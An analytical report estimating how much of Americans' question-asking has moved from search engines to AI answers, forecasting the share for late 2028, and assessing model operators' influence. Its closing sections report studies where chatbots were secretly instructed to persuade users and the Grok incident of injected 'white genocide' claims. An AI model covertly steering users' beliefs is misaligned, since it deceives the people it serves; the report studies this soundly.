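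People who use chatbots for news often want explanation. Across the 45 markets surveyed, 42% of them ask follow-up questions, the most common use overall and in 33 of the markets. About a third ask for summaries, and a third use chatbots to judge whether a source is reliable. The reason people gave most often was that they wanted more depth. Getting the latest news was the second most common use, at 35%, and it led in places such as South Korea and Taiwan, where many people already get their news from aggregators. In Nigeria, current affairs was the second-largest cluster of ChatGPT conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, at 7%.

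Some of this use adds to news reading without replacing a search. Someone who reads an article about a pension reform and then asks ChatGPT how it affects a 58-year-old might never have typed that into Google. In the Digital Content Next survey, news companies lost half as much Google traffic as other publishers, which also suggests that news questions have moved less. The middle estimate is 10%, and the high estimate is 20% in case background questions have moved as readily as other requests for explanation.

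### Shopping and products

Shopping splits in much the same way, because an answer can help people choose a product but can't deliver it. ChatGPT readily searches the web on commercial prompts, so it can include current products in its answers. But YouGov found that only 4% of Americans who search online start with AI when researching a product, compared with 16% when they have a specific question.

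Chatbots also tend to give advice without pushing a purchase, and people have to go elsewhere to buy. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) sorted 383 commercial prompts by their wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used at least one phrase that pushed towards a purchase in its answers to 7 of the 42 prompts that mentioned a transaction, and to none of the 221 that asked for a recommendation.

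After comparing products in a chatbot, people often use a search engine to find a shop. If a woman asks ChatGPT which dishwasher is quietest and then types the model's name into Google to find a shop, she has made the comparison in a chatbot instead of through search, and a review site has lost a reader, but Google still records a search.

In clickstream data, clicks from search engines to brands' own websites fell after ChatGPT Search opened to everyone. This is weak evidence that some questions have moved to chatbots, and the estimated drop is only marginally significant. A middle figure of 12% comes from assuming that perhaps a quarter of product comparisons and hardly any purchases have moved.

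### Local information and known sites

A chatbot could fully answer many local questions, such as whether a pharmacy is open on Sunday, if its information is current. There is less evidence on these than on the other types of question. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots searched the web more often for travel prompts than for health prompts. In Similarweb's data, about 23% of American travel prompts to ChatGPT produced a citation, a much higher share than for other topics. Both findings suggest that chatbots look up answers to questions about places, but neither shows that anyone has stopped using Google for them.

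Google's results page already showed opening hours and phone numbers, so an AI answer adds less, and someone who wants a table for four still has to book it. The middle estimate of 8% is little better than a guess.

When someone searches for a known site, a chatbot's answer can't replace the site itself. Padilla and colleagues estimated that these navigational searches fell after people took up chatbots, but the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is nonzero because some people type a company's name only to find out one fact about it.

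### How much has moved so far

Of the questions people would once have taken to a search engine's links, the table estimates what share of each kind an AI answer now settles, whether from a chatbot or from Google. The estimates are judgements for the United States in late 2026. The finding beside each row informs the estimate but doesn't measure the share.

| Kind of question | Does an answer suffice? | Main finding behind the judgement | Low (judgement) | Middle (judgement) | High (judgement) |
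|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and homework | Usually | Agarwal and Sen's experiment for the middle and high; Wikipedia's 8% fall in human page views for the low | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Coding | Usually, and the user can test it | Fall of more than 90% in new Stack Overflow questions, discounted because posts aren't searches | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Health | For information, but not for diagnosis or treatment | Fall of 40% to 50% in advertisement requests on health and career sites | 15% | 30% | 50% |
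| News | For background, rarely for breaking stories | 1% of Americans prefer chatbots for news; 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions (Reuters Institute) | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Shopping and products | For choosing, but not for buying | 4% of Americans who search online start with AI when researching a product (YouGov) | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| Local information | Sometimes, if it is current | Citations on 23% of travel prompts to ChatGPT (Similarweb) | 2% | 8% | 20% |
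| Reaching a known site | No | No clear fall in navigational searches after adoption (Padilla and colleagues) | 0% | 1% | 5% |

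## Forecasting the share of questions answered by AI

The estimates by kind of question describe late 2026. Several organisations have tried to forecast how the shift will develop, with mixed results, partly because they all forecast search volume or website visits rather than the share of questions that AI answers.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted on 19 February 2024 that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25% by 2026 as chatbots and other virtual agents took over queries. Its press release didn't give a starting search volume, specify a region or define "traditional".

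Alan Antin, the analyst behind the prediction, explained it a month later in an interview with Kantrowitz (2024), *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* Gartner doesn't count searches itself, so Antin used an outside figure of more than 8 billion a day, a quarter of which is 2 billion. To account for that drop, each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million users would have had to give up 20 searches a day. Antin was counting on another company that controls access to the internet, such as Apple, to put an answer engine on its phones. Spread over 1.5 billion iPhones, the drop would be only 1.3 searches a day per phone. Kantrowitz objected that Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine.

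If "volume" means the number of searches, the forecast was wrong. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that queries were growing faster than in the previous quarter, and a year later Pichai said growth was at a five-year high. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger* reports that search engine use was flat up to the end of 2025.

Advertising data provide a further check, because follow-up questions in AI Mode add to an advertiser's bill only if somebody clicks an ad. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months*, reports from Alphabet's filing that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and that each click cost 4% more. Together these increases give about 12%, which matches the growth in Google's search revenue. Ad clicks are still growing, but their growth slowed while query growth sped up, as we'd expect if many of the extra queries are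 follow-ups that earn Google little.

A more generous reading of Gartner's forecast counts only results pages without an AI answer as "traditional". Similarweb found AI Overviews on 43% of US searches in mid-2026. If total searches have grown 30% since early 2024, the number of results pages without an overview has fallen about 26% (0.57 × 1.3 = 0.74). But Gartner wrote about chatbots replacing search engine queries, and people who see AI Overviews are still using Google.

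ChatGPT probably now handles between 1.3 and 1.9 billion search-like prompts a day, close to the 2 billion implied by Antin's reasoning. Google searches still increased, so correctly forecasting chatbot use would not have been enough to forecast how much search would shrink.

Handley (2025), in Semrush's *We Studied the Impact of AI Search on SEO Traffic*, projected that AI search would send websites more visitors than traditional search by early 2028 for topics related to digital marketing and search optimisation. The study covered more than 500 such topics. Handley wrote that other industries would probably see a similar shift, but gave no data for them. Her definition of AI search includes Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as chatbots. She extrapolated from past traffic and adoption rates and added an estimate for visits that website owners can't trace to AI.

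The search consultant Aleyda Solis analyzed Semrush data for 40 leading US sites in travel, finance, property and retail in April 2026. Organic search (unpaid links) brought 20.45% of their visits and AI brought 0.19%, or one AI visit for every 108 from search. For AI to match search by early 2028, the ratio of AI visits to search visits would have to grow about 14-fold each year.

That comparison makes the forecast look worse than it is, because websites generally can't distinguish a click inside an AI Overview from any other Google visit. Alphabet said in October 2025 that Search sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI features in Search were sending billions every week. If both "billions" stand for about the same number, AI features account for a seventh of the clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside overviews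 drew 8% of clicks. By Semrush's definition, there may therefore be one AI visit for every 6 to 11 others. The ratio would still have to grow at least sixfold in about a year and a half, so the forecast will probably miss.

Handley also projected that AI would bring websites about as much economic value as search by the end of 2027, because a visitor from a chatbot is worth 4.4 times as much as one from search, based on the share who become customers. Multiplying Solis's 0.19% by 4.4 gives 0.84%, about 1/24 of the figure for search.

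Publishers made the third forecast. For the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 268 media leaders estimated how search traffic would change over three years. On average they expected a fall of 43%, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%.

The publishers' forecast of a 43% fall over three years works out to about 17% a year. Chartbeat had just measured a fall of 33% in a single year, and 38% in the United States, so the forecast implied that the decline would slow to about half its pace. It hasn't slowed so far, as Google Search referrals in Chartbeat's data fell 40% in the year to July 2026. If that fall was steady, publishers lost about 22% in the first six months of the forecast period, and at the same pace their losses will reach 43% in early 2027, two years earlier than forecast. The poll wasn't a random sample, and its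 respondents' companies aren't the same as Chartbeat's clients, but the gap is wide enough that the forecast looks too optimistic.

### A procedure for the AI share

A forecast of the AI share itself takes six steps.

1. Fix the quantity and the date. Here they are the AI share, counting both chatbots and search engines' own answers, in the United States in late 2028.
2. Take a starting value for chatbots.
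3. Choose a rule for how it grows.
4. Check the result against the kinds of question people ask, since a written answer can't settle all of them.
5. Add the questions that search engines settle with their own AI.
6. Vary the doubtful inputs and state a range.

A forecast can start from the ratio of ChatGPT's search-like queries to Google's. The public data fit a ratio of one-tenth better than the one-fifth that OpenAI claims. *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume* (Stox) explains how Ahrefs reached 12% by classing 65% of ChatGPT use as search.

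Whichever value we choose needs several corrections, some upward and some downward. Other chatbots have almost a fifth of chatbot sessions, and Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported in February that they were gaining. Including them raises 0.2 to about 0.25, and including Bing and the smaller search engines lowers that slightly. OpenAI probably leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from training alone, which would make 0.2 too low. But the figure also seems to be worldwide, which would make it too high for the United States, where Graphite's data showed chatbots to be much smaller relative to search than in the world as a whole. The calculations below use 0.2, because most people will start there, and show 0.1 beside it.

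### Why the odds grow, and not the share

If chatbots answered 16.7% of all questions and their share doubled every year, they would answer 67% after two years and more than 100% after three, which is impossible. A forecast therefore has to assume that growth slows as the share gets large.

Forecasters usually handle this by working with the odds, which here means the number of chatbot questions divided by the number of search queries. Twenty chatbot questions for every 100 searches makes odds of 0.2. Odds can grow without limit while the share stays below 100%, because

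share = odds / (1 + odds)

If the odds grow by the same factor every year, the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. New products often spread in roughly this way, because few people have heard of them early on and few are left to persuade later.

If g is the yearly growth factor, the odds after t years are

odds(t) = odds(0) × gᵗ

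If the odds start at 0.2 and are multiplied by 1.5 each year, they reach 0.3 after one year and 0.45 after two. AI's share is then 0.45 / 1.45, or 31%.

| Yearly growth in the odds | Chatbots' share in late 2028, starting at 0.2 | Chatbots' share in late 2028, starting at 0.1 | Years until chatbots match search, starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 20% | 11% | 17 |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 18% | 4 |
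| 2 times | 44% | 29% | 2.3 |

The last column is useful for judging other people's forecasts. Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* (2025) publicised a projection that ChatGPT would pass Google's search traffic by 2027. For that to happen, odds of 0.2 would have to grow fivefold by the end of 2027.

The odds that a question goes to a chatbot rather than Google can rise without Google losing any searches. Suppose Google's searches grow 10% a year, from 100 to 121 over two years, while the odds rise from 0.2 to 0.45. Chatbot questions then rise from 20 to 54, and Google's share of the total falls from 83% to 69%.

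### How fast the odds are growing

The growth factor for the odds is the growth in chatbot questions divided by the growth in searches. No company publishes either, so we use growth in users and sessions instead.

By Handley's figures, ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold between October 2023 and April 2025, or about fourfold a year. Growth has since been far slower. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reports nearly 900 million users around December 2025, and Altman cited 1.2 billion at the end of September 2026. That is growth of a third in about ten months, or roughly 1.4-fold a year.

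If searches are growing 10% a year, which is a guess, 40% growth in users raises the odds of a question going to a chatbot rather than a search engine by about 27%. Graphite's count of sessions for six chatbots rose 37% in the year to September 2026, which raises the odds by about 25%. Gemini is growing faster than ChatGPT, and Pichai said in July that its daily users had tripled in a year. If every rival tripled and ChatGPT grew 40%, chatbots together would grow about 70% and the odds about 55%.

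The middle row of the table is therefore close to the fastest growth these figures support. For the odds to double every year, the number of users would have to keep growing and each user would have to ask over 50% more questions every year. If the odds grew by a factor of 1.1 a year, chatbot questions would grow about 21% a year, roughly half the recent rate.

Some figures point to much faster growth, but they are misleading.

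Rand Fishkin's 2024 estimate, reported by Search Engine Roundtable, implies odds of 0.05, compared with OpenAI's 0.2 two years later. The two figures count different things, but if they were comparable, the odds would have nearly doubled each year.

Fry claims that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, a rate that would triple its users in a year if it continued. But OpenAI never said when ChatGPT reached 1 billion users.

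Visits to websites from AI have grown faster than any other measure. SE Ranking's *AI traffic grew 16x from 2024 to 2026* implies fourfold growth a year, but from almost nothing. These visits are also a poor guide to how much people use AI. AI's share of website traffic peaked at 0.35% in October 2025, fell through December and recovered early in 2026. SE Ranking calls this a seasonal pattern, which is plausible but hard to establish from one cycle.

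User growth may also overstate growth in questions, because people who take up a chatbot late probably use it less than early users did. But if existing users ask chatbots more of their questions as the answers improve, questions may grow faster than users. The survey calculation suggested that a small group of heavy users asks most of the questions, so changes in their habits could outweigh a hundred million new accounts.

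### A ceiling from the kinds of question

A logistic curve with no ceiling eventually gives chatbots every question, including the ones that only a website can settle.

Broder's query log gives a rough idea of the largest share of searches AI might eventually handle. In that log, 48% of queries were informational and 30% were transactional. If AI could in time handle all of the informational queries, 40% of the transactional ones and none of the searches for a known site, its maximum share would be 48% + 12%, or 60%.

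Those proportions are 25 years old, and chatbots also attract questions that nobody used to type into a search engine. If there were 20 such questions for every 100 old ones, and AI answered all of them, AI could answer at most 80 out of 120 questions, or 67%.

The growth rule can take a ceiling into account. Instead of dividing chatbots' share by everything else, we divide it by the part they could still gain:

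adjusted odds = share / (ceiling − share)

With a share of 16.7% and a ceiling of 60%, the adjusted odds are 0.385. If they grow 1.5 times a year, they reach 0.87 after two years, which converts to a share of 60% × 0.87 / 1.87, or 28%, compared with 31% without the ceiling. The ceiling matters more when growth is fast. At 2 times a year, it lowers the two-year forecast from 44% to 36%, while at 1.1 times it lowers the forecast by less than a point.

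Middle estimates suggest that AI already answers perhaps 70% of coding questions and 40% of requests for an explanation. Much of the easy growth has therefore happened, and further growth has to come increasingly from questions about health, news and shopping, where people have more reason to check the answer or visit a website.

### Adding the search engines' own AI

The 28% leaves out everyone who searches Google and settles for the AI answer there. If a is the chatbots' share of all questions and b is the share of searches that AI settles on the results page, then

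total = a + (1 − a) × b

The formula multiplies b by (1 − a) because b applies only to the questions that still go to search engines. With a = 0.28 and b = 0.4, chatbots answer 28 of every 100 questions and the other 72 go to a search engine. AI answers 40% of those 72, or about 29, for a total of about 57.

The value of b depends on how often an AI answer appears and how often it settles the question. Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear vary widely. The Reuters Institute put it at about 10% of US results in January 2026, while Xponent21, using a tool that tracks 8,000 keywords, reports 60% for November 2025. A keyword list can give a rare query as much weight as one that millions of people type every day, so its percentage may be a poor measure of the share of actual searches. Similarweb's 43% is a better basis for estimating b.

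The share of overviews that settle the question is less certain. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a range of 18%, if overviews settled only searches that would otherwise have led to a click, to 72%, if they settled every search that ended on the page. The midpoint is 45%.

AI Mode has to be added separately. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, and between 70% and 94% of its sessions end without a click to an outside website.

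| Scenario | Searches in AI Mode | Settled there | Other searches with an overview | Settled by the overview | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 7% | 80% | 43% | 45% | 24% |
| Late 2028, low | 7% | 80% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Late 2028, middle | 20% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Late 2028, high | 40% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

The low scenario keeps Google's products much as they are and assumes that overviews settle fewer questions than the midpoint suggests. The middle scenario assumes AI Mode triples its share in two years. That is a large increase, but follow-up questions from AI Overviews now lead to AI Mode, and its share rose steeply within a few months of that change. In the high scenario, AI Mode becomes close to the default, and a slightly smaller share of its searches end there because people also use it for shop and login searches.

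With b at 24%, AI already answers about 37% of questions in late 2026 if chatbots start at odds of 0.2, and 31% if they start at 0.1.

### The range for late 2028

| Chatbots' share (a) | b = 20% | b = 40% | b = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (odds start at 0.1 and grow 1.1 times a year) | 29% | 47% | 60% |
| 20% (odds start at 0.2 and grow 1.1 times a year) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| 28% (odds start at 0.2 and grow 1.5 times a year, with the 60% ceiling) | 42% | 57% | 68% |
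| 44% (odds start at 0.2 and grow 2 times a year, with no ceiling) | 55% | 66% | 75% |

The 68% and 75% forecasts exceed even the higher of the two ceilings, 67%, so they can come true only if AI starts to answer questions that now require a website. The two inputs also limit each other. If 60 or 67 of every 100 questions suit a written answer and chatbots take 28 of those, then 32 to 39 of the 72 questions left for search engines suit one, which caps b at between 44% and 54%. The 57% forecast is possible but would leave AI little room to grow after 2028.

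The 57% also depends on OpenAI's starting value. If the starting value is 0.1 instead, with the same growth and ceiling, chatbots reach 17% and the total is 50%. Recent growth in users and sessions also suggests a factor below 1.5. The best single estimate is therefore that AI will answer about half of all questions in the United States in late 2028, with about an 80% chance that the share falls between 35% and 65%. That probability is a judgement, because there is no earlier forecast of this share to test it against.

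Halving the chatbots' starting value lowers the total by 7 points, while halving b from 40% to 20% lowers it by about 15. The forecast therefore depends more on what Google does with its results page than on whether OpenAI's one-fifth figure is right, even though that figure gets much more attention.

### What could break the forecast

Growth could stop. ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat for a year before rising again in the summer of 2026. If growth of 1.5 times a year came only from new users, ChatGPT would go from 1.2 billion weekly users to 2.7 billion by late 2028, more than the number of people who saw an AI Overview in a month in 2026. Most of the later growth would probably have to come from people asking more questions, and nobody knows how many more they would ask.

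Changes to the defaults on phones and browsers could move many questions at once, and a smooth curve can't represent that. If there are 20 chatbot questions for every 100 searches and an update sends a tenth of those searches to a chatbot, there will be 30 for every 90. The odds rise from 0.2 to 0.33, more than a year's growth at a factor of 1.5. Antin was wrong in 2024 partly about timing, since he expected such a change within two years, and it could still happen. The change could also favour Google, which makes both a chatbot and a search engine. In July 2026 Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as one "seamless" search experience. If Google made AI Mode the starting page, b would jump while a might fall.

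Financial pressure could instead lead Google to keep AI answers off the searches that earn the most. According to Ehsan, Alphabet's shares fell almost 14% in the days after the company said that AI Mode earns less per query, and its capital spending left it with negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion for the quarter. But Google also has a reason not to lose those searches to ChatGPT, and Pichai said in July that the cost of an AI Mode response was the lowest since launch.

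Advertising could slow the growth of chatbots or help pay for it. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would show pictures of sponsored products. Its ads had previously consisted of a name, a logo and a link. 凤凰网 quotes Fry as saying that ads have not hurt use, though he has an interest in saying so, and people might tolerate a small logo more readily than a picture. Still, search engines have carried ads for decades without losing their users, so a large effect seems unlikely.

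Courts and regulators could change either input. ChatGPT's search probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing, along with OpenAI's own index, according to the same article. A ruling that gave rivals access to Google's search data could improve ChatGPT's answers, and a ban on paying for default placement would open phones to more competition. Rules about AI Overviews would affect b instead. Britain's opt-out for websites has had little effect on overviews so far, but a rule that made Google pay for each source might lead it to show fewer overviews.

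AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps for someone, could make the counts meaningless. Google is adding agents to Search, and 75% of the media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey expect such tools to have a large or very large impact on news. If people hand 1 in 100 of their searches to an agent that sends 20 queries for each, the total rises from 100 queries to 119. Google would seem to be growing fast if the agent sent those queries to Google, and the odds would rise sharply if OpenAI counted them as ChatGPT searches, even though people had no more questions than before. Agents might also raise the ceiling, because one that books a table or buys a dishwasher completes a task that now requires a website.

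### Which figures would settle it

OpenAI could settle most of the uncertainty about a by publishing the number of prompts that ask for information in one country in one month. It would need to count each prompt once, however many searches it triggers, and list answers from training alone separately. Google could do the same for b by publishing the number of searches people make, with AI Mode follow-ups and agents' queries listed separately, and the share that end on an AI answer without a click or another search. Both companies have the records, but neither has much reason to release them in an easily comparable form. The best substitute would be a panel that records activity in phone apps as well as browsers.

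Two of the older forecasts are still open. Semrush's runs to early 2028 and has perhaps a 5% chance of coming true as Semrush defined it. The publishers expected search traffic to fall by 43% by early 2029, and there is roughly an 85% chance that it will have fallen by more.

Other questions that anyone could check by the end of 2028 would also help, and the probabilities here are rough judgements.

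- Will OpenAI report at least 2 billion weekly ChatGPT users? About 55%. Recent growth would take it past 2.3 billion, but growth has been slowing.
- Will Similarweb find that AI Mode has at least 20% of US Google searches in any month? About 45%, and lower if Google merges it so completely into ordinary search that nobody can count it separately.
- Will Alphabet report a year-on-year fall in search queries for any quarter? About 5%, partly because it publishes query growth only when it chooses to.

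## Estimating how much influence passes to model operators

If AI answers about half of Americans' questions by late 2028, as the forecast suggests, the companies that write the answers will have some say in what people believe. A model operator is a company that runs an AI model and decides how it answers. OpenAI is one, and so is Google, which runs both the Gemini chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. An operator's influence depends on four things:

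- how many questions it answers
- how much freedom it has over each answer
- how far its answers change what people believe or choose
- how easily people can compare its answers with others, or leave

An operator's influence is roughly its share of questions multiplied by how much its answers change people's minds. An operator that answers a third of all questions still has little influence if its answers rarely change anyone's mind. Some of this influence predates chatbots, because search engines could already steer people by choosing which links came first.

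### How many questions each operator answers

AI now settles an estimated 31 to 37 of every 100 American questions, and the table divides these among the companies. It gives ChatGPT 81% of chatbot questions, its share of sessions in Graphite's September count. It credits every AI answer on a search page to Google, which slightly overstates Google's number because Bing shows them too.

| Who settles the question | 10 chatbot questions per 100 searches | 20 chatbot questions per 100 searches |
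|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | 22 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 14 |
| Other chatbots, including Google's Gemini | 2 | 3 |
| All AI answers, per 100 questions | 31 | 37 |

On these estimates, Google writes 55% to 71% of the AI answers, even without counting Gemini, and OpenAI writes 24% to 37%. Google, which already ran the largest search engine, therefore probably writes the most AI answers too. This depends on how many questions the overviews settle. If they settle only the searches that would otherwise have led to a click, Google's number falls to about 11, and ChatGPT would be ahead in the right-hand column.

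ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots has shrunk, at least on the web. Its share of visits to AI websites worldwide fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to Similarweb. Gemini rose from under 9% to around 27%, and Claude from about 2% to 9%. Visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat while visits to the others grew. Graphite's figure of 81% is higher because it includes apps, where ChatGPT is strongest.

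Rivals are growing quickly in apps as well. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) cites Similarweb data showing that monthly users of American apps rose 435% in a year for Meta AI, 349% for Claude and 87% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT started from a far larger base, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot still uses it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, according to Pew, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 49% use any chatbot.

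### From ranking links to writing the answer

A search engine influences people mainly through the order of its links. In the best-known test of this, *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw the pages that favoured one candidate listed first.

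The biased rankings raised the number of people who backed the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that almost nobody noticed it. The 20% is a relative figure, so if 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, 60 did afterwards. Four of the five experiments asked Americans to choose between the leaders in an Australian election, and most knew nothing about them. In India, where the participants were voters in a real campaign, the rise was only about 11%.

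A written answer gives the operator more to decide than a list of links does. Suppose a woman wants to know whether to vote for a local bond that would pay for a new school. Google's links might take her to the school district's page, a newspaper article and a leaflet from a taxpayers' group, all in their original words. A chatbot gives her a 200-word answer, and the operator's model determines whether the tax increase comes before or after the current school's leaking roof, how firmly the cost is stated, and whether the taxpayers' group appears at all. If she reads only the answer, she can't see what the model left out.

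**Sources.** The operator also decides which sources the model reads and which it shows. Only about 7% of American ChatGPT prompts produced a citation in May 2026, so most answers gave readers no source to check. Answers that do cite sources don't always cite the obvious ones. States United Democracy Center (2026), an American pro-democracy group, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to questions about elections from late 2025 and early 2026. Fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

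Even small layout changes affect where people go. In May 2026, ChatGPT replaced footnote-style citations with clickable brand names. Similarweb found that homepages received 26% to 29% of the visits ChatGPT sent to websites before the change and about 62% by the end of the month. Readers' interests hadn't changed in those few weeks, so the shift came from OpenAI's change to the links.

Operators write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model follows in every conversation and that users normally don't see. They also adjust the model's behaviour after its initial training, in a stage called post-training. A change to either can quickly alter the answers to millions of questions.

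The clearest case involved Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and promised to publish its prompts in future. So one edit was enough to alter what a chatbot told people about a disputed public matter. People noticed quickly because the claims appeared in unrelated conversations, and a change that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

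Since 2023 OpenAI has paid publishers, including Axel Springer and News Corp, for the use of their journalism. Under the Axel Springer deal, ChatGPT can summarise articles from titles such as Politico and Business Insider, including some paywalled ones, with a link to the original. These deals could make answers more accurate by giving the model good reporting it otherwise couldn't read. They also give OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer some newspapers to others. The choice of partners matters even if OpenAI never favours them deliberately, because a model can't summarise an article it has no access to.

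**Advertising.** The share of American ChatGPT chats with an ad rose from 14% in May 2026 to 26% in June, The Next Web reports from Similarweb's data. Similarweb's own article describes the 26% as a share of responses, but the share of chats is the safer reading because a chat with one ad may include many responses without any. About a third of the ads appear with the first response, before the user has revealed much about what they want, and people click on only 0.5% of them.

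OpenAI says that ads don't affect the answers, and Google has long said the same about its links. Labelled ads are also easy to recognise, so they add little to OpenAI's power over beliefs. Commercial pressure on the answers is a bigger worry. In Similarweb's data, users visited a chatbot's recommended brand two to four times as often as a rival. Some of them probably liked the brand already, but a gap of that size gives advertisers a strong reason to want the recommendation more than the ad.

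### What AI can do when it sets out to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

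A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model, which moved people by about 7 points. A month after talking to one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The operator's changes to a model affected its persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, probably because a model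 that makes 25 factual claims in one conversation starts to run out of true ones.

The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the same thing with candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is a large shift for an election in which most people had made up their minds, and more than video ads typically achieve.

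Campaign ads are a useful yardstick for chatbots' influence because politicians already spend heavily on them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with campaign-style videos in two experiments with 19,145 people. A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, while the estimate for a video was 5.9. In the first experiment, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok broadly the least, 3 to 4 points behind. No model refused to persuade.

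*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had models argue for real British petitions without revealing that they were trying to persuade anyone, and more people signed.

All of these studies used models instructed to persuade and participants paid to listen. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). These conditions differ from those people face when they look up a candidate's record.

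### What carries over to ordinary answers

When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade, people seem to learn about as much from it as from a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this in 2024 and 2025. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British people to use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot group finished about 6% to 10% sooner.

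Researching a topic also moved people's political opinions slightly towards more progressive views, again by the same amount with either tool. This experiment is the closest to a direct measurement of how much more a chatbot affects beliefs than search does when people ask the same question, and it found no difference. It was small compared with the persuasion studies, used four topics and three models, and couldn't detect a slant that affects one question in fifty.

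In a follow-up with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o to argue for one side, and this made no measurable difference to beliefs compared with an ordinary GPT-4o. The apparent conflict with the *Science* study may come from the different tasks. Luettgau and colleagues asked people to check whether specific statements were true, and someone checking a fact may take the fact and ignore the attempt to persuade.

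The best evidence on a chatbot that hides its purpose comes from an experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants spent four weeks getting used to it. Then, for eight weeks, a randomly chosen group of just under half got a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive chat about the same policy.

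| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The 1-point figure could easily be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

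The hidden version had few chances to promote basic income, and a sentence or two in a reply about, say, household budgets did little to persuade the people who saw it. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so, even though the team had added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more chances. People who did get the message moved by 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average but only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most chances had more than twice as many conversations containing the message as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

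Another test in the same project may be closer to ordinary information seeking, because the topic was already set and the operator only had to slant the replies. During the first four weeks, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, the chatbot had instructions to portray social media more positively. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

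Among people who ask about the subject, a hidden slant seems to have between a fifth and a half of the effect of open persuasion. Averaged over all users, many of whom never ask, it has about a tenth of that effect. An unslanted answer probably influences people no more than a search would.

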